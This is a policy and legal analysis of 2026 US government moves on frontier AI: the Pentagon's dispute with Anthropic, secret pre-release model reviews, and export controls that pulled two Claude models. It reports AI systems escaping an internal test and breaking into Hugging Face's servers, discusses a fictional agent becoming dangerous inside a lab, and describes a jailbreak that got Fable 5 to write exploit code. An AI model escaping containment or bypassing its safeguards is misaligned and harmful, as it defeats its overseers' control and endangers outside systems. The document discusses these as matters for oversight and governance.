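*AI 2027*, published two months before OpenAI's award, correctly predicted that the government would use an "other transaction" agreement. This wasn't hard to guess, since the Pentagon often uses them for AI. The scenario had large-scale defence contracting starting in late 2026. The real agreements began more than a year earlier, though very little money is on record for them.

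In both the story and reality, the government and the labs expanded their contracts through amendments. OpenBrain's amendments give officials more and more power inside the company, ending with the Oversight Committee, while the real ones have mostly brought the labs further into the military. OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 provides for company engineers to work alongside military personnel, including in combatant commands. It also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it, so outsiders can't tell who oversees what.

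In AI 2027, the fictional lab OpenBrain accepts new terms to keep the White House's support. Real labs have similar reasons to cooperate, but Anthropic refused a term it disliked, and the Pentagon could not use the contract to make it agree.

The government in *AI 2027* also has only one lab worth controlling. The real Pentagon got the terms it wanted by turning to Anthropic's competitors. But after dropping Anthropic, officials could no longer add conditions to its contract, and within weeks Anthropic had the most alarming model in the country, Claude Mythos.

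## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's networks because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. When the company refused to drop these limits in February 2026, the government banned its products and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which have so far reached opposite results.

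### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits, set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always contained the two limits. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

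In autumn 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, from December to early March. Amodei thought AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He objected to autonomous weapons because he didn't think Claude was reliable enough for decisions with such grave consequences. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

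The argument became public in January. Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" wording. Hegseth also said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The distrust grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on January 3. Media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

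Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it supply Claude without the limits. Using the DPA would imply that the government needed Claude, which conflicted with the threat to ban it as a security risk.

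Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain risk designation. He also barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that this ban would apply to Amazon and Google, which supply much of the computing power Anthropic needs.

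The next day, OpenAI announced a deal for classified work that it said had limits much like Anthropic's and more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement. If the limits were as strong as Anthropic's, the government was punishing one company for terms it had accepted from another. But Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it tied the limits to laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change. That reading fits better with Hegseth's January order. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

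Even then the talks continued, though the two sides never reached a deal. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording, saying "I think we are very close here".

### Could the Pentagon have used the DPA?

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on it. A priority order would not have helped, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude. To change the terms, the Pentagon would have needed the Act's little-tested Title I powers to compel a contract or allocate services.

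Rozenshtein, writing the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, thought the legality would depend on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same Claude without the contractual limits, the government could argue that it was asking for an existing product on new terms, since the model's weights and abilities would be the same. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them.

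The regulations help both sides a little. A company may reject a priority order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Bullock thought neither side had a clear-cut case. Rozenshtein thought the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

Evidence from the later lawsuit also supports the government on this point. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Removing them would have required changing the contract but not the model, so it is hard to call the result a different product.

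The Pentagon might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safety restrictions. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA does not clearly let the government order a company to make something it doesn't already sell. Two federal agencies have claimed that the act does allow this, but James Baker, the former military appeals judge, argues that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, which might cover retraining.

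The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Pentagon would have had a stronger case than the FBI, because the DPA does grant a power to compel companies, while the All Writs Act, which the FBI relied on, only fills gaps in court procedure.

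Forcing Anthropic to retrain its model would raise a free-speech problem that changing the contract terms would mostly avoid. If deciding how a model should behave is similar to an editor's judgment, the government would be making Anthropic express values it rejects. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that the First Amendment protects some choices about what an algorithm shows people, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

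Because refusing a DPA order is a crime, Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. A judge can do that within days, but until then the Pentagon could have used Claude on its own terms.

### The two supply-chain laws

Hegseth made determinations against Anthropic under two laws that let the government exclude a supplier whose products could compromise its computer systems. Endrias and Rozenshtein compared the laws on March 2 and assumed that he had used only one of them. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the determinations until March 19, ten days after it had sued.

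| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the supplier | None required | Normally 30 days, with a chance to respond |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts, if Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence issue orders too |
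| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review these orders |
| Latest ruling | Judge Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25 |

Under section 3252, a supply-chain risk is the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the defence secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

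Anthropic was an odd target for either law. Congress passed the first around 2010 because it feared that a global supply chain had exposed military networks to attack, and it wrote the second with companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky in mind. Endrias and Rozenshtein found only one earlier use, in September 2025, when the director of national intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. They knew of no case against an American company.

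The lack of notice under section 3252 makes sense for a hostile foreign supplier, which may have no constitutional right to a hearing, but an American company does have that right. Anthropic's foreign investors included state funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which are not US adversaries. Anthropic says it also gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

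Neither law supported everything Trump and Hegseth announced on February 27. Section 3252 covers only the Pentagon's purchases for sensitive systems, so it can't justify removing Claude from the Treasury or banning private trade with Anthropic. When the government wanted to keep Huawei's equipment out of federal contractors' systems, Congress passed a law to do so. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had no statutory basis. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they also told the court that the section 3252 designation left contractors free to use Claude for their other work. A contractor with an ordinary licence could even use Claude to write software for a military system.

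### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation while the case went on. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The government appealed, but the two sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled in the other case.

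On April 8 three judges of that court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of a court managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. They had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful. In the meantime, Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies.

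Many outsiders supported Anthropic in court, including retired military officers, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

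On August 27 Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims, meaning the undisputed facts were enough to decide them without a trial. The government's whole case for the section 3252 designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't do either, because a model does not change once it is installed, Anthropic cannot access it on the military's systems, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before use.

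The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. But they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart, and that Michael had based this distrust largely on the company's public statements. He had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

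Lin also held that the designation did not meet the terms of the statute. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, which does not include openly insisting on a contract term. She found no sign that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The under secretary for intelligence should have produced the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael's friendly email of March 4 made it harder to believe that he considered Anthropic a hostile party. So did the government's later interest in Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency reportedly started using in April.

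Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully. On September 3 the Pentagon said the supply-chain risk label still stood. That was correct because Lin had no power over the designation under the 2018 act.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that the 2018 act covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. He read this as requiring no bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". Katsas also held that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude. In his view, the lack of advance notice did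 no harm because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth turned the company down in June.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute to mean deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". On that reading, it did not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

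Henderson's reading seems more convincing. Every AI lab trains its models to behave in some ways and avoid others, so if that counts as manipulation, a defence secretary could designate almost any of them. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, but the same is true of the models the Pentagon bought instead. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Still, Katsas had a point that "any person" is broader than "an adversary". He said he did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

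The two courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive. Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, while Lin thought it had retaliated against the company's public criticism. The February ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because Hegseth said what would happen if Anthropic didn't sign. But the ultimatum also undermines the Pentagon's security argument, since a company willing to sabotage its own models would be just as dangerous after signing. Michael's complaints about the press are good evidence for Lin's view. Hegseth may well have wanted both to win the contract dispute and to punish Anthropic for arguing in public.

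On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

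### Is a supplier's veto a security risk?

The Pentagon's argument about reliability doesn't depend on the fear of sabotage, because the military might also lose a tool it needs if it and the supplier disagree about what a limit means. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company to decide.

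Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accused Lin of giving this uncertainty too little weight in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. The institute also accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The Pentagon added that ending its own contract would not have been enough, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military.

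Anthropic's supporters can answer that its "veto" was quite weak. If a commander had broken one of the limits, Anthropic would have had a claim for breach of contract, but it could not have stopped the operation and might never have learned of it. The company says its two limits had not affected any government mission. Hegseth was willing to keep Claude on military networks for six more months, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's ban.

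A model's own refusals are a harder problem, because they can stop an operation even if nobody at the company intervenes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. But a refusal in combat would be much more serious, and the military can't test for every situation in advance, so it has good reason to use several suppliers, whatever limits they put in their contracts.

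The Pentagon could have dealt with most of this by choosing another company. Amodei had offered to help with the move, and Hegseth told him there were many other vendors. Michael's memo hadn't mentioned the problem of Claude inside contractors' products, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has excluded. The reliability argument therefore justifies replacing Claude in military systems, but not banning it at agencies outside defence, and still less ordering private companies to boycott Anthropic.

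### The dispute and the scenarios

In *AI 2027*, the government uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) and OpenBrain's contract to concentrate computing power and gain a role in running the company. The Pentagon threatened to use the same law to remove Anthropic's limits on military use of its model, but it did not try to take the company's chips or join its management. A government can want both kinds of control. In this dispute, however, the lab was more cautious than the government, contrary to the idea that the state would restrain reckless labs.

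The dispute is closer to the soft nationalization that Cheng and Katzke predicted than to a partial nationalization, in which the state seizes the technology or else destroys the company. Unlike in their prediction, the pressure failed to change Anthropic's terms. Endrias and Rozenshtein described Hegseth's approach as close to the beginning of a partial nationalization, but that overstates what happened, since Anthropic kept its model and was preparing to sell shares to the public by October.

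The scenarios cover courts even less. In *AI 2027*, the heads of five labs let the president shut down their AGI projects without suing. Anthropic sued over a much smaller loss, and Judge Lin blocked most of the government's actions within 17 days. A president who tried to merge the labs against their will could expect similar lawsuits.

Courts might not stop a president in time. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule on the designation, and by then the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee is created only about eight months after OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2 to officials. The court had also refused to suspend the designation, partly because the country was at war, and a president racing China to superintelligence would make the same argument. Judges have even less room to intervene under other laws, including the export controls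 that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

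## Government review of new models before release

While the Pentagon was replacing Claude, other officials were trying to control who could use Anthropic's newest model. The White House had no system for doing this in April 2026. It had one by August but would not publish the rules.

### What changed the administration's mind

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Attackers can exploit such flaws until the software's maker fixes them, so it matters a great deal whether attackers or defenders get the model first. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a limited group of organisations, mainly so they could repair important software before similar models became common.

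Around the end of April the White House asked Anthropic not to widen that group, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government, even though the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk two months earlier.

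No law gave the White House this power. Anthropic could have refused, but it would have risked worsening its already bad relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer accepted that a private company shouldn't decide alone who gets such a model, but complained that officials had no fixed threshold for stepping in.

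A request to one company could not solve the problem for long. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos and that Chinese labs were trying to catch up. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible executive order. Some officials wanted the government to see new models before release but not to have the power to block them.

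### The signing called off in May

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on May 21. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of them were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American labs and give China the lead. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

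Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* described a leaked draft that let labs give the government access to new models up to 90 days before a wider release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that labs had recently released six models within three months. If a lab waited the full 90 days, a competitor might overtake its model before the wider release.

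Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the extra security was worth the delay. They also doubted that cancelling the order would keep the government out of AI. Without the order, they thought, officials would still get access through private channels, on terms improvised each time, and would probably overreact after a serious AI cyberattack.

Trump's supporters were divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted him to sign the order. Days before the ceremony, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked for mandatory testing.

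Trump signed a revised order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable changes. The maximum early-access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary was added to the officials the agencies must consult. Sacks now supported the order and called the shorter period a "game changer" because labs could take part without delaying a release. His claim is plausible if a lab shares a model while it finishes its own tests.

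### How a model becomes "covered"

The review applies to a "covered frontier model", which the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) defines by a classified threshold for "advanced cyber capabilities". The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, has the most important role.

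| Official or agency | Role in the review |
|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Decides which models are covered |
| Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) | Develop the classified tests and design the framework for working with labs |
| National cyber director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the framework and on which models are covered |
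| Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Advises on the tests and the framework |
| CAISI | None by name, though it is part of that institute |

A lab first asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the lab can give officials access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets and the model's security. The lab and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so these partners can strengthen critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities. The order also set up a clearinghouse to collect software flaws and coordinate repairs, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE.

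Under the order, the 30 days come before the lab gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as the period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. Chilson also noticed that the NSA has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. The whole process could therefore take much longer than 30 days if the lab went along with it.

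The NSA knows a great deal about hacking and what foreign governments can do. But its interests differ from those of companies trying to fix software flaws, because it sometimes keeps flaws secret to exploit them. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, would have preferred to build the review around CAISI because it is civilian and usually open about its work. He worried that foreign customers would distrust a model that an American spy agency had approved.

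CAISI is still part of the process. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the new reviews would probably resemble existing tests, many of which CAISI had been running. But officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

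The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model just because it could help someone design a biological virus or might escape its makers' control. Yet that spring Bessent, whose department helps lead the review, had warned that AI could let somebody "back into something that's 10 times worse than Covid".

Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A president couldn't create a licensing requirement by executive order anyway. The clause also doesn't limit the government's other powers. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, and that month officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. After that, it would have been risky for a lab to treat the review as optional.

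### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the order's deadline, but it would not disclose the contents. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the tests and threshold but not the framework itself. A White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

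Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July. On August 4, officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among them.

Most public information about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's hacking tests would miss. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment that limits which employees can use it and keeps detailed logs of who does. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

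Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes sense for testing, because a lab may change an early version a lot before releasing it. But if reviewers find a serious problem, the lab has little time to fix it before the planned release.

The framework excludes open models, which is hard to defend on security grounds because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open models later.

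Before the August 4 meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to the administration to ask how officials decide that a model is a national security risk, which agencies decide, what legal authority supports the export-control orders, and what a company can do if it disagrees. They also warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if the government could cut off American ones without notice. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, interviewed in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), thought customers chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt, but he agreed that unpredictable policy made the problem worse.

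The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The government soon handed over 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages reveal little except that two White House technology officials took part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but at the end of October the national cyber director's office refused to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, citing national security among its reasons. That fits poorly with the official's remark in August, because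 the law's national security exemption covers only classified records. However, some of the 30 may be classified even if the framework isn't.

### Should the rules be secret?

Officials have said very little to defend the secrecy, but there are reasonable arguments for some of it. If a lab knew the test questions, it could train its model to do well or badly on them. Foreign governments might learn from a published threshold which kinds of attack the NSA fears most. Companies may also share more with reviewers who promise to keep it confidential.

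These are good reasons to protect the tests and the labs' trade secrets, but much weaker reasons to hide the procedure. Knowing who is on the review panel or how to appeal wouldn't help a lab cheat on a hacking test. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks only for unclassified material, including the framework's text, the names of participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

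Secrecy also makes favouritism easier. A trusted partner learns about a powerful model before its competitors do, and a company that officials leave out may never find out why. Judge Lin found that the administration had already punished Anthropic for criticising it, so this worry isn't far-fetched. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs have complained that the big ones know rules they can't see. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objected to the hidden criteria, and by September a coalition from both left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

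Safety researchers make the more practical complaint that outside experts can't point out gaps in the government's testing if they can't see what it covers. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed accounts of the incident on August 26. Protect Democracy points out that nobody outside the process can tell whether the government tests for this kind of behaviour.

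Ball also pointed out that most of the labs' researchers have no security clearance, so they may not know whether the model they are training is above the threshold.

### Promises of outside audits

In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the force's leaders as the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs. The task force soon told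 labs to report incidents in which their models misbehave (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On December 3 the White House published dates for the September commitments, which originally had none. Each company agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

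The audits could still fill a gap in the June order. Throughout the year, an auditor can examine how a lab monitors its models, while the federal reviewers see a model only when it is nearly finished. But the White House seems to have left each company to choose and pay its own auditor, which is the same problem Bullock saw in the Illinois bill.

### Putting review into law

OpenAI published a plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on the day Trump signed the order. OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws nationally and then override the state versions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It also wanted a stronger CAISI to be the government's main institution for frontier AI, whereas Trump's order gives the NSA the deciding role.

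A statute would have some clear advantages over the current order, which creates no rights that a lab could enforce against the government. Congress could set deadlines for reviewers, require them to give reasons and let a lab appeal to a court. It could also fund the work for several years, and no one could undo the statute by phoning the president.

OpenAI would also benefit from such a law. It would face one set of rules, and a large company can afford compliance costs that might strain a startup. That doesn't make the plan bad, but Congress would have good reason to ask smaller labs for their views. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act overlaps with the plan and would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model. OpenAI's competitors might fear that power less if the rules for using it were public.

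### The labs' own calls for limits

Labs have also asked for limits on AI development itself. In spring 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to pause development so it could work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems, Transformer reported. By September several leading developers had called for a collective slowdown.

The calls became more urgent in November. On the 24th, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

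On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

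Even with a better measure, the harder question of who decides whether a lab's safeguards are adequate would remain. Each lab has an interest in passing its own model and holding back its competitors. A government reviewer could settle disputes, but only if the labs trusted it and it had enough expert staff. Antitrust law normally discourages competitors from agreeing to limit their products, but the president could give the labs some protection under Title VII of the Defense Production Act.

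Dario Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published on November 30, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for an agreement. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is roughly right, one lab acting alone can't slow the field much, which is a strong argument for a common rule.

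### Review in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February 2027, but the government never sets up a general system for reviewing models. The real review system came earlier, covers several companies, and allows more time than the week outside testers get with Agent-3-mini in the story. But Agent-3-mini's safeguards are very hard to get around while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, so the government's fear is that terrorists might get hold of its weights, which a longer review before release would do little to prevent.

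The real system might also miss the models that matter most in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-4 for its own research, and Agent-4 becomes dangerous without ever being released to customers. Under Trump's order, a lab gives the government access in the weeks before it plans to share a model with others, so the order sets no date for access to a model the lab doesn't plan to share. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, which shows that a model can do harm before release.

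Amodei has started a small experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. OpenBrain had no such delay, and neither Trump's order nor the published deadlines for the labs' audits require one.

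## Export controls that took two Anthropic models offline

Ten days after President Trump signed the order for voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic had released both on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Because the two are the same underlying model, only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities.

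### What Amazon found

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards. Fable identified several software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, who had left the White House but defended its decision, said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused (Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All eight models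 it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who read the findings and thought Amazon's testers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask".

Anthropic also argued that the jailbreak had got past only the outer edge of its defences. Smaller AI models called classifiers check requests to Fable and its answers for dangerous content. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who bypassed them would probably still get nothing useful for an attack.

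Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but it is specific, and it makes the "cyber weapon" description hard to accept. Officials may have had a better reason to worry, because a small flaw in the safeguards could help someone find a larger one. Anthropic expected people to eventually find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but it had said so when it launched Fable, after the US government had helped test the safeguards.

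### The order of June 12

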